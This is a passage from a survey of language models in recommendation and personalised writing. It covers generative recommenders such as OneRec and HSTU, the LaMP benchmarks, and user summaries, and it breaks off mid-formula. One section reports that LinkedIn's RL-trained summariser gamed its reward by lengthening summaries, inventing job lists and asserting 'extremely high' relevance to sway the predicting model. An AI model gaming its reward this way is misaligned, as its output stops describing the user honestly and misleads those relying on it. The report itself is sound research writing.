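Always choosing the most likely next code can miss the item with the highest overall probability. Suppose the first code is 1 with probability 0.40 and 2 with probability 0.35. If the next two codes in the best continuation after 1 have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, that item's overall probability is 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. If those in the best continuation after 2 have probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, that item's overall probability is 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.17. Recommenders therefore use beam search, which keeps several partial codes at each step and ranks the finished ones.

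Some of the codes a model generates may not match any item. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), on a generative recommender at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, found that after reinforcement learning more than half of the generated codes matched no video. Adding a reward for valid codes raised their share to 95%. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (Yi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also addresses this, by restricting the search to codes that exist in the catalogue.

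TIGER is a language model only in its architecture. It has about 13 million weights, compared with LLaMA's seven billion, and its vocabulary consists of item codes and user tokens, so it can't write a sentence. Information about language comes from the text encoder that helped produce the item codes. TIGER learns which items follow which entirely from users' histories.

### Knowing the plot and knowing the audience

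A language model may be able to describe a film's plot in detail but still be poor at predicting who watches it. Plots and reviews are public, but streaming services usually keep private their records of which accounts watched which films, and in what order. Descriptions are an imperfect substitute for these records. For example, a cartoon about a lost dog and a programme about getting babies to sleep don't have similar descriptions, but the same parents may watch both.

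*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, 2024) presents HSTU, Meta's generative recommender. According to NVIDIA, HSTU's input is a chronological sequence of items and the user's actions on them, such as likes and clicks. In an offline retrieval test, the content of the items was useful, but users' behaviour was much more useful. A version of HSTU with only the record of interactions put the right item in its top 100 in 35.6% of cases, compared with 11.6% for a version with only the content and 29.0% for Meta's older recommender.

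If the missing knowledge is about other users, a developer could add it to the prompt. Pouryousef and Montazer (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Understand Collaborative Signals?*, using a public set of 100,000 ratings by 943 people of 1,682 films. They hid 20% of each person's ratings and sampled 350 people who had rated many films and 350 who had rated few. For each person, they found the users with the most similar ratings, put some or all of those users' ratings in a prompt, and asked GPT-4.1-mini for ten films the person had not yet rated. They compared its lists with those from matrix factorisation by how many of the hidden films each list included and how high it ranked them.

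The layout of the prompt made a large difference. Prompts that only listed the similar users' ratings often did worse than matrix factorisation, and including more users made the results even worse. Better prompts left out films the person had already rated and instructed the model to reason from the patterns in the rest. A fuller version also gave each film's average rating and number of ratings. With these prompts, the model beat matrix factorisation and improved as more similar users were included.

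The result suggests that a language model can use collaborative information, but not that it had any beforehand. The retrieval step, a neighbourhood method much like GroupLens, had already done much of the filtering by choosing whose ratings to include. The paper compares the prompts only with matrix factorisation and omits the obvious baseline, a plain weighted average of the same neighbours' ratings. The omission matters because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple neighbourhood methods often beat complex ones. The model also answered with film ID numbers rather than titles, so its knowledge of plots may have contributed very little.

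GPT-4.1-mini did better on people with few ratings, while matrix factorisation did better on people with many. Pouryousef and Montazer suggest two explanations, and the more plausible is that a shorter history leaves less to confuse the model. The other is that two or three hidden films are easier to hit with ten guesses than 20 or 30 are, but by chance alone, ten guesses are more likely to include at least one of 30 films than one of three.

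### New users and new items

Text is most useful at cold start, because a new film has a description before anyone has watched it and a new user can say what they like before rating anything. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's general knowledge as another outside source of information for these cases, alongside item attributes, social or other links, and data from related services. Once thousands of people have watched the film, the system can learn most of what the description would provide, and much more, from their behaviour.

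Semantic IDs extend this advantage to generative recommenders. A new heist film gets codes like those of older heist films, so the model can recommend it without having seen it in anyone's history. Rajput and colleagues found that semantic IDs improved retrieval of items with no past interactions. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, cites deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta in which adding semantic IDs as extra input to conventional ranking models also improved cold-start performance.

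In a live test at Kuaishou, however, views of cold-start videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the lighter version when the company deployed the second version of OneRec, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). One likely reason is that a model trained to predict what people watched learns mostly from videos that already have an audience. Yi and colleagues found a related problem in distillation, where a student model learns from another model's probabilities. The student rarely generated the codes of unpopular items, so it received little training on them and favoured popular items more with each round. Codes let a model recommend new items, but how often it does so still depends on the training data.

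### Live tests at large platforms

HSTU has the largest headline result. Zhai reports that when HSTU replaced Meta's older ranking model in live tests, the main engagement measure rose by 12.4% and the main consumption measure by 4.4%. The system has up to 1.5 trillion weights, and the platform has billions of users. In retrieval, adding HSTU to the existing sources of candidates raised the two measures by 6.2% and 5.0%, while replacing the main existing source with it raised them by only 5.1% and 1.9%. The older source was evidently still finding items that HSTU missed.

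OneRec aimed to replace the separate retrieval and ranking stages with a single model. Kuaishou tested it for a week on 5% of traffic in two apps with 400 million daily users. When the model only generated recommendations, time in the apps barely changed, rising 0.01% and 0.06% over the existing system, and likes fell by 2% or more. When Kuaishou added a reward model to choose among the recommendations, much as a ranking stage would, time in the apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24% over the existing system.

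The baseline also inflated OneRec's gains. To save computation at busy times, the existing system reused results from earlier requests for some users, and OneRec took over part of this traffic. Kuaishou also ran a comparison group in which the existing system always computed fresh results. Against that group, OneRec's gains fell to 0.20% and 0.55%.

Later tests often use an earlier generative model as the baseline, so they measure progress within the generative approach. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes ULTRA-HSTU, Meta's upgrade of HSTU. At Kuaishou, *PROMISE* (2026) improves the search for codes, and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate decoders for watch time, sharing and new videos.

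A few recent tests use a conventional baseline. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) changed Meta's ranking system to choose a whole list of videos instead of scoring each video separately. Yi and colleagues tested HERO on the homepage of 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site, against a traditional recommender and an existing generative one. *ConnectionMind* (2026) is the closest of these to an ordinary language model. It combines Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a graph of users' social connections.

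| System | Size and length of test | Baseline | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec, Kuaishou | 5% of traffic, one week | Staged recommender, partly with stored results | App time +0.54% and +1.24% |
| *PROMISE*, Kuaishou | 5% of users per app, about 20 million, seven days | Earlier generative model | App time +0.12% and +0.13% |
| ULTRA-HSTU, Meta | 30 days | HSTU | Consumption +4.11%, engagement +2% to +8% |
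| *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, Kwai Brazil | 7.32% of devices, seven days | OneRec with one decoder | App time +0.37% |
| *ConnectionMind*, Meta | Tens of millions of users, several weeks | Graph neural network | Watch time +0.43% |
| LIGE-GR, Meta | Groups of about 1.5% to 2% of users | Conventional ranking | Time spent +1.14% on Instagram Reels, +0.72% on Facebook Video |
| HERO, Alibaba | Three equal groups, 15 days | Traditional recommender; existing generative one | Sales value +25.3%; +3.4% |

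The companies that run these systems designed the tests, chose the baselines and decided what to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. Failed tests are less likely to be published. The test groups are large enough to detect very small effects, and Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in app time as statistically significant. Its users spend more than two hours a day in the main app, according to *SWIM* (2026), so OneRec's 0.54% increase comes to roughly 40 seconds per person per day. That may be worth a lot to the company, but it is weak evidence that the recommendations serve users better.

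Offline scores remain a poor guide to the size of live gains. In logged data, ConnectionMind found 88% more of the right items in its top ten than the production system did, but when used live it raised watch time by 0.43%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the offline result alone would suggest a much bigger change for users.

### Has collaborative filtering gone?

Some evidence supports the claim that language models have replaced collaborative filtering. In Kuaishou's local services business, OneRec raised sales value by 21% and was then used for all requests. HERO's gain over a traditional recommender was also large, at 25.3%. On services like these, generative models can replace older systems, and few companies starting today would choose plain matrix factorisation as their main recommender.

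These models still do collaborative filtering, because they predict one person's next choice from patterns in other people's choices. Even OneRec's codes reflect behaviour. Before assigning them, OneRec trains the videos' embeddings so that videos with similar audiences end up close together. Without that step, two videos might get similar embeddings just because both show fruit or wine.

Most of these systems aren't language models in the everyday sense either. They use the same architecture and training methods but learn mainly from logs of behaviour. The original OneRec report lists integration with large language models as future work, and Kuaishou has since moved in that direction. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) adds a slower model that reasons about what to recommend, and reports higher revenue than the existing system in a ten-day test on part of local services, with 5% of traffic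 in each group. General language ability was not enough for ConnectionMind, however, whose version with the social graph far outperformed a plain Llama model almost nine times its size in an offline test.

The staged pipeline also remains in use. SWIM's seven-day test on Kuaishou's main feed replaced only the component that picks the final list and left retrieval and ranking in place. Srinivas and colleagues present LIGE-GR as an upgrade to conventional ranking, partly because replacing a mature system would discard years of improvements. *TGR* (2026) describes how Tencent combines old and new retrieval in a single step. Tencent's model generates 50 codes for each request, turns each one back into a vector and fetches the ten nearest items, which gives an ordinary ranking model up to 500 candidates.

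## Retrieving from a user's past writing

Researchers can test personalised writing offline, much as they test recommenders. They hide a text that someone wrote, give the model that person's other texts and some information about the hidden text's content, and measure how closely the model's version resembles the original. They don't need to recruit participants, so they can run the test on thousands of people's writing at little cost.

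Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) built *LaMP*, the benchmark that most later work on this design uses. They chose retrieval augmentation to avoid keeping separate weights for each user.

### The seven LaMP tasks

Each LaMP task pairs an input with an output from a real person, and adds a profile of the same person's other work.

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Source |
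|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A paper's title and two other papers | The one its author cited | Scientific papers |
| Film tag | A film's description | The tag this user gave it, out of 15 | MovieLens, a film-rating site |
| Product rating | The text of a review | The number of stars | Amazon |
| Headline | A news article | Its headline | HuffPost |
| Paper title | An abstract | The paper's title | Scientific papers |
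| Email subject | An email | Its subject line | Avocado, a restricted email collection |
| Tweet | ChatGPT's rewording of a tweet | The original tweet | Twitter |

In the first three tasks, the model outputs a label, so they resemble recommendation more than writing. In the citation task, the wrong option is usually a paper that one of the author's co-authors cited, so the two options tend to be on similar subjects.

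The profiles are large. In tests on new users, their average size ranges from about 18 tweets to 287 news articles. Salemi and colleagues included only researchers with at least 50 papers and reviewers with at least 100 reviews.

LaMP splits the data in two ways. The user split trains on some people and tests on others. The test users still have full profiles, so this is not the cold-start problem that recommenders face with new users. The time split tests on each person's latest texts and builds the profile from earlier ones. It is closer to real use, because in the user split a profile can include texts written after the one being tested.

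### Measuring resemblance

LaMP measures accuracy on the citation and film tasks, and the average error in stars on the rating task. For written text, it uses ROUGE, which counts the words that two texts share. If the real headline is "Easy pasta for busy weeknights" and the model writes "Weeknights call for easy pasta", four of the five words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.8. ROUGE-L counts only the longest sequence of matching words in the same order, here "easy pasta", and gives 0.4. A third headline, "Quick suppers when time is short", means much the same but shares no words with the original, so it scores zero on both.

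### Choosing and using the examples

To write a subject line, the system uses the new email as the search query. A retriever ranks the user's old emails, and the system takes the top few. It puts each one in a template that reads, roughly, "this subject" is the title for "this text", then joins them and adds the new email with an instruction. The models in the original experiments could read only 512 tokens. Salemi and colleagues reserved half of these for the request, so four retrieved emails got 64 tokens each, and longer emails were cut short.

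They compared three retrievers with a random choice from the user's profile:

- BM25 looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight.
- Contriever, a neural network, turns texts into embeddings and looks for the closest ones.
- Recency takes the newest texts whatever they are about. It applies only to the time split.

No retriever did best on every task. With a single retrieved text in the user split, Contriever did best on citations and headlines, while BM25 did best on paper titles and email subjects. In the time split, taking the newest item gave an accuracy of 0.691 on citations, against 0.688 for Contriever and 0.682 for BM25. BM25 remains common in newer work. *CARD* (2026) uses it because neural retrievers are slower and only sometimes slightly more accurate, and *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses it to fetch three past texts for each LaMP request.

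The simplest way to use the retrieved texts is to put them all in one prompt. LaMP calls this in-prompt augmentation, and it works with any language model, even one not trained for it. The alternative, fusion-in-decoder, needs a model with one network for reading (an encoder) and another for writing (a decoder). The encoder reads each retrieved text separately, alongside the request, and the decoder draws on all the results as it writes. This let Salemi and colleagues use 16 texts instead of a handful, but they had to train the model for it.

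### How much of the gain is personal?

The main results come from FlanT5-base, a small model with 250 million weights that Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned for each task. The scores are for the user split and show accuracy for the citation and film tasks and ROUGE-1 for the four writing tasks. Lower scores are better only for product ratings.

| Task | No retrieval | Random item, any user | Random item, same user | BM25, one item | Contriever, one item | Tuned, in prompt | Fusion-in-decoder |
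|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.754 |
| Film tag | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.556 | 0.642 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| Headline | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.180 |
| Paper title | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.450 | 0.431 |
| Email subject | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.586 | 0.572 | 0.587 | 0.567 |
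| Tweet | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.517 |

"Tuned" means the researchers picked the retriever and the number of items that worked best on separate validation data. Fusion-in-decoder did better than the single prompt at choosing labels but worse at all four writing tasks. Salemi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23.5%, but the gain ranges from under 4% for tweets to 55% for email subjects.

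In the email row, the tuned profile raises ROUGE-1 by 0.208, from 0.379 to 0.587. A random email from the pool of all users raises it by 0.094, so about 45% of the gain could come from including any example at all. Replacing that email with a random one by the same user adds only 0.013. Choosing the user's most similar email with BM25 adds another 0.100, and tuning adds 0.001.

Almost all of the gain beyond that from a random example therefore comes from finding a similar email. This makes it hard to tell whether the model has learned anything about the person, because the most similar email may belong to the same thread and have nearly the same subject line, which the model could copy. Copying is easier in the user split, where the profile can include later replies. In the time split, the total gain is only 0.068.

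Email subjects are the extreme case. For film tags, product ratings and paper titles, using a random item from the common pool gave worse results than using no item. For citations, a random item gave about a tenth of the gain from the tuned prompt.

The table lacks an important comparison, with *relevant* text by somebody else. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on the six tasks other than the email one, because LaMP's public files do not include the text of the emails. It replaces the user's records with records from other people that match in content, length and, where possible, date. It then measures the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the user's real output. Compared with no profile, the user's own records raised this by 0.041, matched records from other people by 0.024, and random records from other people by 0.012.

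Nearly 60% of the gain thus remained without the user's own records. The rest of the gain is better evidence that retrieval can pick up something personal, though it is a gain in probability and may not make the text noticeably better. The result also suggests why using other people's texts can work. CFRAG, which Liu and colleagues describe, retrieves texts from users with similar histories, much as collaborative filtering would.

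### Training the retriever on the final text

A search engine can learn what is relevant from clicks, but nobody has recorded which of a person's old emails would help a model write the next one. In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) therefore test old texts one at a time. They put a text in the prompt and have a frozen language model write an answer. To measure how useful the old text was, they score the answer against what the person actually wrote, which the model has not seen.

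Suppose three old emails lead to subject lines with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One of their two training methods, knowledge distillation, turns these scores into target probabilities:

target(d) = exp(score with d) ÷ Σ exp(score with each candidate)

The targets are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44, and training moves the retriever's probabilities toward them. ROUGE runs from 0 to 1, so no email can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The training signal is therefore rather weak even when one email is far more useful than the rest.

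The other method is reinforcement learning. The retriever picks an email according to its current probabilities. Its reward is the resulting score minus the score from the email that the untrained retriever would have picked. If that was the middle email, picking the best one gives a reward of 0.3 and becomes more likely, while picking the worst gives a reward of −0.3 and becomes less likely. Both methods start from Contriever and, to save computation, train only on the 16 texts it ranks highest.

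Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani also trained a model to choose among six options for each request: no profile, BM25, recency, Contriever and the two trained retrievers. The better version of this model generates an answer with each option, then picks the one with the highest predicted score. The next table gives results for the time split with FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights.

| Task | No profile | Contriever | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Best of six options |
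|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.655 | 0.672 |
| Headline | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.203 |
| Paper title | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.477 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Email subject | 0.335 | 0.401 | 0.415 | 0.394 | 0.433 |
| Tweet | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.448 | 0.461 |

Training the retriever helped with citations and headlines but slightly lowered the scores for paper titles. Choosing between options usually helped more. Some of that gain may come from having six drafts to choose from, because the other systems wrote only one. A version that uses less computation, choosing before anything is written, scored 0.426 on email subjects, so extra drafts can't explain all of the gain.

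In the paper, using no profile was best for between 8.5% and 18.4% of inputs, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues later found a similar problem with long prompts. Across six tasks, average quality was highest with five retrieved records and fell with ten. The answer was worse than with no profile for 23.2% of inputs with five records and 31.7% with ten. These results give little reason to put a whole profile in the prompt, although today's models could fit most of these profiles. Liu and colleagues' method, ENOUGH, adds one record at a time and learns when to stop, sometimes before adding any.

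### Scores of newer models

Liu and colleagues tested ENOUGH with Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model with nine billion weights. Their results can be compared with those from 2023 because both use LaMP's time split.

| Task | FlanT5-base, fine-tuned (2023) | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Qwen3.5-9B, Contriever (2026) | Qwen3.5-9B, ENOUGH (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.714 | 0.634 | 0.645 | 0.686 |
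| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.564 | 0.466 | 0.498 | 0.539 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.266 | 0.603 | 0.314 | 0.269 |
| Headline | 0.177 | 0.158 | 0.188 | 0.199 |
| Paper title | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.482 |
| Tweet | 0.516 | 0.382 | 0.488 | 0.530 |

All four columns show results with the user's profile in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B is clearly better than GPT-3.5, but with ordinary retrieval it beats the tiny model from 2023 only on headlines. The comparison favours the older model in one respect, because Salemi and colleagues had trained it on thousands of examples of each task, and Qwen3.5-9B had no such training. Knowing how HuffPost words its headlines evidently improves scores a lot. Comparisons between other papers also need care, because LaMP's organisers hold back the test sets and some papers, such as *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026), report scores on the validation data instead.

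Larger models do not reliably score higher. In one comparison from *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025), the Qwen model with 32 billion weights had a lower error on product ratings than the one with 1.5 billion (0.355 against 0.525), but also a lower ROUGE-1 on paper titles (0.304 against 0.455). The larger model probably chooses different words from the author's, which ROUGE penalises, rather than being so much worse at naming papers. Liu and colleagues, however, found that going from 4 to 27 billion weights in the Qwen3.5 family raised ROUGE by 0.4 to 2 points on a scale of 100.

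### Longer texts

A subject line leaves little room for style. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to longer texts, averaging about 90 to 300 tokens. The model must complete an email, write an abstract from a title and keywords, write a product review, or write a Reddit post from its summary. The paper added METEOR, a score that also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word.

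The evaluation included the same random controls as LaMP. The scores are ROUGE-1, for GPT-3.5 on users whose texts were not used to tune the system.

| Task | No profile | Random text, any user | Random text, same user | Retrieved texts, same user (up to four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.388 | 0.416 |
| Reddit post | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.269 | 0.290 |
| Product review | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 0.286 |

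Here a random text from the common pool doesn't help, so the gain can't come from merely seeing an example. A random text by the same user also helps little, except perhaps for reviews. The system again has to find a text on a similar subject. The exception is abstracts in the time split, where a random text from any user raised the score from 0.369 to 0.382, and the author's own retrieved abstracts raised it only to 0.383.

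Email completion again shows by far the largest gain. With LLaMA2, an open model with seven billion weights, retrieval nearly doubled ROUGE-1, from 0.177 to 0.349, and more than doubled ROUGE-L, from 0.111 to 0.299. In reviews and Reddit posts, ROUGE-L is about half of ROUGE-1, because long texts rarely use the same words in the same order. In the emails it is 86% of ROUGE-1, which suggests that the model reproduced whole passages, perhaps a signature or a standard closing paragraph. Copying a signature is useful to someone writing an email, but a model can do it without learning how the person writes.

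### Predicting a text and wanting it

A good score on held-out writing is evidence that a system can predict a person's habits, such as the subjects they return to, their stock phrases and the length of their titles. That matters to someone who wants an assistant to draft in their voice. But the held-out text may not be the version the person would like best. A journalist might prefer the model's headline to the one they published, and an email subject line may have been typed in a hurry. ROUGE measures overlap with the held-out text, so a change in wording can lower the score even when it improves the writing.

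Salemi and colleagues acknowledged in the LaMP paper that metrics like ROUGE take no account of the user. Salemi and Zamani later noted that the user's version is only one of many acceptable responses, which is a weakness of tests that compare a model's output with that version. Netflix's offline tests had a similar weakness.

Scoring by shared words also fails to separate style from subject. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* identifies separating the two as a central difficulty in research on writing style. An old email that supplies the right project name can raise the score as much as one that supplies the right tone. Some of the tasks also provide information that a personalised system would otherwise have to infer. The LongLaMP review task, for instance, gives the model the user's star rating and summary of their experience, so it doesn't have to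 infer whether they liked the product.

A model may also have been trained on the hidden headline or tweet, since most of LaMP's texts were public on the web. Salemi and colleagues included the restricted emails for this reason, but the restrictions have also kept the email task out of many later studies.

Researchers have begun to supplement ROUGE with other judgements. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) also reports a score from an LLM judge, although such judges can favour their own outputs. Liu and colleagues had people compare headlines and tweets without knowing which system had written them, and ENOUGH won 58.7% of the comparisons overall. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and they were judging how well a text matched somebody else's style. Liu and colleagues did not ask the writers themselves whether they would have used the texts.

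### From writing samples to questions

LaMP-QA, a benchmark by Salemi and Zamani, shifts the task from imitating users to answering their questions. It uses questions that people asked online, and each person's profile consists of their earlier questions. Each question comes with a narrative in which the asker explains what they want to know and why. The benchmark turns this narrative, which the system never sees, into a list of about five points that a good answer should cover.

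An LLM judge marks the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each point. An answer marked 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 gets 5 out of 10, or a score of 0.5. The test set has 767 questions on art and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture, according to *Pathways of Thoughts* (2025).

Judging an answer by the asker's own account of their needs comes closer to what the user wanted, because the standard is the user's own and many different answers can meet it. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* instead took one reference answer per question from another benchmark, because it needed a single text for comparison.

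Salemi and Zamani tested Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the scores over the three subjects:

| What the model used | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.416 |
| The question and a random other user's history | 0.347 |
| The question and the asker's history | 0.428 |
| The same, with a plan written before the answer | 0.453 |
| The asker's history, after training with written feedback | 0.469 |

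Ordinary retrieval from the user's own history scored only 0.012 higher than using the question alone, and it lowered the score on lifestyle questions. It scored 0.081 higher than using another user's history, but only the comparison with the question alone shows whether a developer should use the profile at all.

The best result came from a method in which a second model reads the narrative during training and explains how to improve each answer. The first model learns to write the improved answer directly, so it needs neither the narrative nor the feedback after training. Part of the improvement could be specific to this judge, because training used its scores to select the most helpful feedback. Other methods have the same weakness, including one in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) whose reward depends partly on the benchmark's list of points. However,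 human raters preferred Salemi and Zamani's method to the strongest alternative by 44% to 23%, with the rest tied.

Some LaMP-QA questions also depend on facts that the user's history doesn't contain. One person asked how to refinish the trim around a front door. A system found the same person's earlier question about a deck and inferred that the trim was probably cedar or redwood too. According to the hidden narrative, the trim wasn't wood and might be some kind of composite. A better retriever might not have helped, but an assistant able to ask questions might have asked what the trim was made of.

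## Condensing a user's history into a summary or a vector

Retrieval picks out the few records that most resemble the current request, so it can miss a pattern that no single record shows. A user's habit of giving almost everything five stars, for example, only shows across dozens of reviews. Putting the whole history in the prompt would help, but long prompts are slow and expensive. LinkedIn's text about a member averages about 5,000 tokens (Arora, Tao and colleagues, *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), and its search has about half a second to rank results. *Less Is Personal* found that extra records can also make answers worse.

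A system can condense a user's history into a written profile summary or a numerical user vector. People can read the summary, but only the model trained to use the vector can process it.

### Prompted summaries

Richardson, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, wanted personalisation fast enough for a voice assistant, so they had a large model summarise each user's history in advance. When a request came in, the system added the stored summary and one retrieved record to the prompt, and a small model, FlanT5-base, wrote the answer.

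The summary prompts differed by LaMP task. For headlines, the model had to write a template of the author's headlines and avoid anything generic. For product ratings, it had to give just two numbers, the score the person most often gave in positive reviews and the score they most often gave in negative ones.

| Task | No profile | Four retrieved records | Summary alone | Summary and one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
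| Citation (accuracy) | 0.516 | 0.709 | 0.738 | 0.743 |
| News category (accuracy) | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| Product rating (error) | 0.311 | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.277 |
| Headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.152 | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| Paper title (ROUGE-1) | 0.424 | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.448 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.510 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.512 |

With a summary of the user's history and 75% fewer retrieved records, the system did about as well or better on every task except headlines. The summary alone helped a lot with citations and news categories but didn't help with paper titles or tweets. The news summary contained only the name of the journalist's most frequent category, yet it was almost as useful as four retrieved articles. In matrix factorisation, correcting for each user's average helps in much the same way.

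*Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of a user's record are worth keeping. The researchers combined the inputs from one set of LaMP records with the outputs from another, so that, for example, headlines appeared beside the wrong articles. The scores depended mainly on whose outputs the prompt contained. Mismatched pairs worked about as well as correct ones, except for product ratings, where a rating of 4 means little without its review.

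Leaving out the inputs is therefore a simple way to compress a history and fit in more records. It raised ROUGE-1 on headlines from 0.182 to 0.188, and the F1 score on film tags, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned tags, from 0.571 to 0.626. Placing the most relevant records first also helped. These tests used short prompts and models with at most seven billion parameters, so the effects may be smaller in current models.

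Wu and colleagues also conclude that a record's owner matters more than its similarity to the request. This finding seems to conflict with *Less Is Personal*, where matched records from other people produced nearly 60% of the gain. The difference is probably due to the controls. Wu and colleagues searched a random pool of other people's records no larger than one person's profile, so even the closest record may have been on a different subject. *Less Is Personal* looked for close matches, which makes it the stricter test.

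### Training a summary on what it predicts

Richardson and colleagues had to decide in advance what each summary should contain. A developer would rather have the summariser learn this, but there is no single correct summary for it to imitate, because the same person can be described in many acceptable ways. LinkedIn instead trains its summariser by rewarding summaries that help another model predict what the member does next.

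Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, describe the training. A model with 1.7 billion weights reads a member's profile, professional content, searches and past actions, but not the most recent action. It writes a summary, and a second model uses the summary to predict what the member did with the last job. The reward for a summary s is

R(s) = correct × (1 − λ_len × ℓ(s) + λ_qual × q(s))

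Here "correct" is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if wrong. The length penalty is ℓ, and q is a larger model's score for how factual and relevant the summary is. The two λ values set the weight of each term.

Suppose that λ_len is 0.2 and λ_qual is 0.5, and that a nurse has just applied for a part-time job at a clinic. The summariser writes two candidates:

- **Summary A:** "Intensive-care nurse, eight years. Now searching for part-time clinic work." Its length penalty is 0.2 and its quality score 0.8. The second model correctly predicts that she will apply, so the reward is 1 − 0.04 + 0.40 = 1.36.
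- **Summary B:** a longer account of her qualifications and hospital experience, with a length penalty of 0.6 and a quality score of 0.9. The second model predicts that she will ignore the clinic job, so the reward is 0.

Training compares each reward with the group average, here 0.68, and makes summaries like A more likely and summaries like B less likely. If both predictions had been wrong, both rewards would have been zero and this example would not have changed the summariser.

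Summary B had the higher quality score but earned nothing, because the formula counts quality only when the prediction is correct. It therefore encourages truth only among summaries that predict well. A summary as short as A with a quality score of zero would still earn 0.96 if it led to the right prediction.

### What LinkedIn's summariser learned

Arora and colleagues tried several other rewards. The simplest was 1 for correctly predicting whether a member would apply for a job and 0 otherwise. Another depended on how confident the second model was in the right answer, and a third on how well it ranked five jobs.

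At first the summaries kept getting longer, since a longer text is more likely to include something useful for the prediction. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth but didn't stop it. LinkedIn then subtracted 0.00001 × (length − 150)² from the reward for summaries over 150 tokens. The penalty is 0.1 at 250 tokens but 0.9 at 450, almost as much as the reward for a correct prediction. Summaries settled at around 150 tokens.

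The summariser also learned to add a ranked list of jobs the member might like, sometimes with little basis in the member's data. LinkedIn now subtracts a point for any summary with more than one paragraph. With the confidence reward, one summary stated that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high", which may make the second model more confident but doesn't describe the member.

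LinkedIn tested the summaries in a model that predicts engagement with jobs. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| Information about the member | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hand-built text features | 0.743 |
| Summary from a prompt, without this training | 0.743 |
| User vector | 0.745 |
| Raw text, 750 tokens | 0.747 |
| Summary trained on ranking five jobs | 0.749 |
| Summary trained on single predictions | 0.769 |

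The improvement came from training, since the prompted summary was no better than the existing features. The comparisons with raw text and with the vector are less convincing. The raw text was 750 tokens long, while the average member had 5,000, and the vector entered only at the final layer of a model built to read text. The benefit also seems to depend on what else the model receives. When Borisyuk and colleagues added a summary to a model that already had the member's profile and recent activity as text, AUC for clicks rose only from 0.673 to 0.677.

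In a two-week A/B test of job search, the trained summaries raised the click-through rate by 1.48% and applications by 1.2% compared with the hand-built features. This is good evidence that the summaries changed members' behaviour, but not that members found better jobs. The test didn't compare summaries with vectors, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from using readable text.

Summaries go out of date, so LinkedIn, which has more than 1.4 billion members, rewrites up to 25 million of them each day. It chooses members whose profile, applications or level of job-search activity has changed.

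Another approach is to update the old summary instead of starting again. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, train a model, AlignXplore+, to do this. The reward for an early summary includes the average reward of the later summaries built on it, which encourages the model to keep details that may become useful. Updating still lost some information, with an average score across nine benchmarks of 73.2%, compared with 75.1% for summaries of the full history.

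### Giving the model a vector

PPlug, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, turns a person's whole history into one vector. An encoder first converts each past text into a vector hᵢ and the current request into a vector x. PPlug then weights each past text by how well it matches the request:

wᵢ = exp(x · hᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(x · hₖ)

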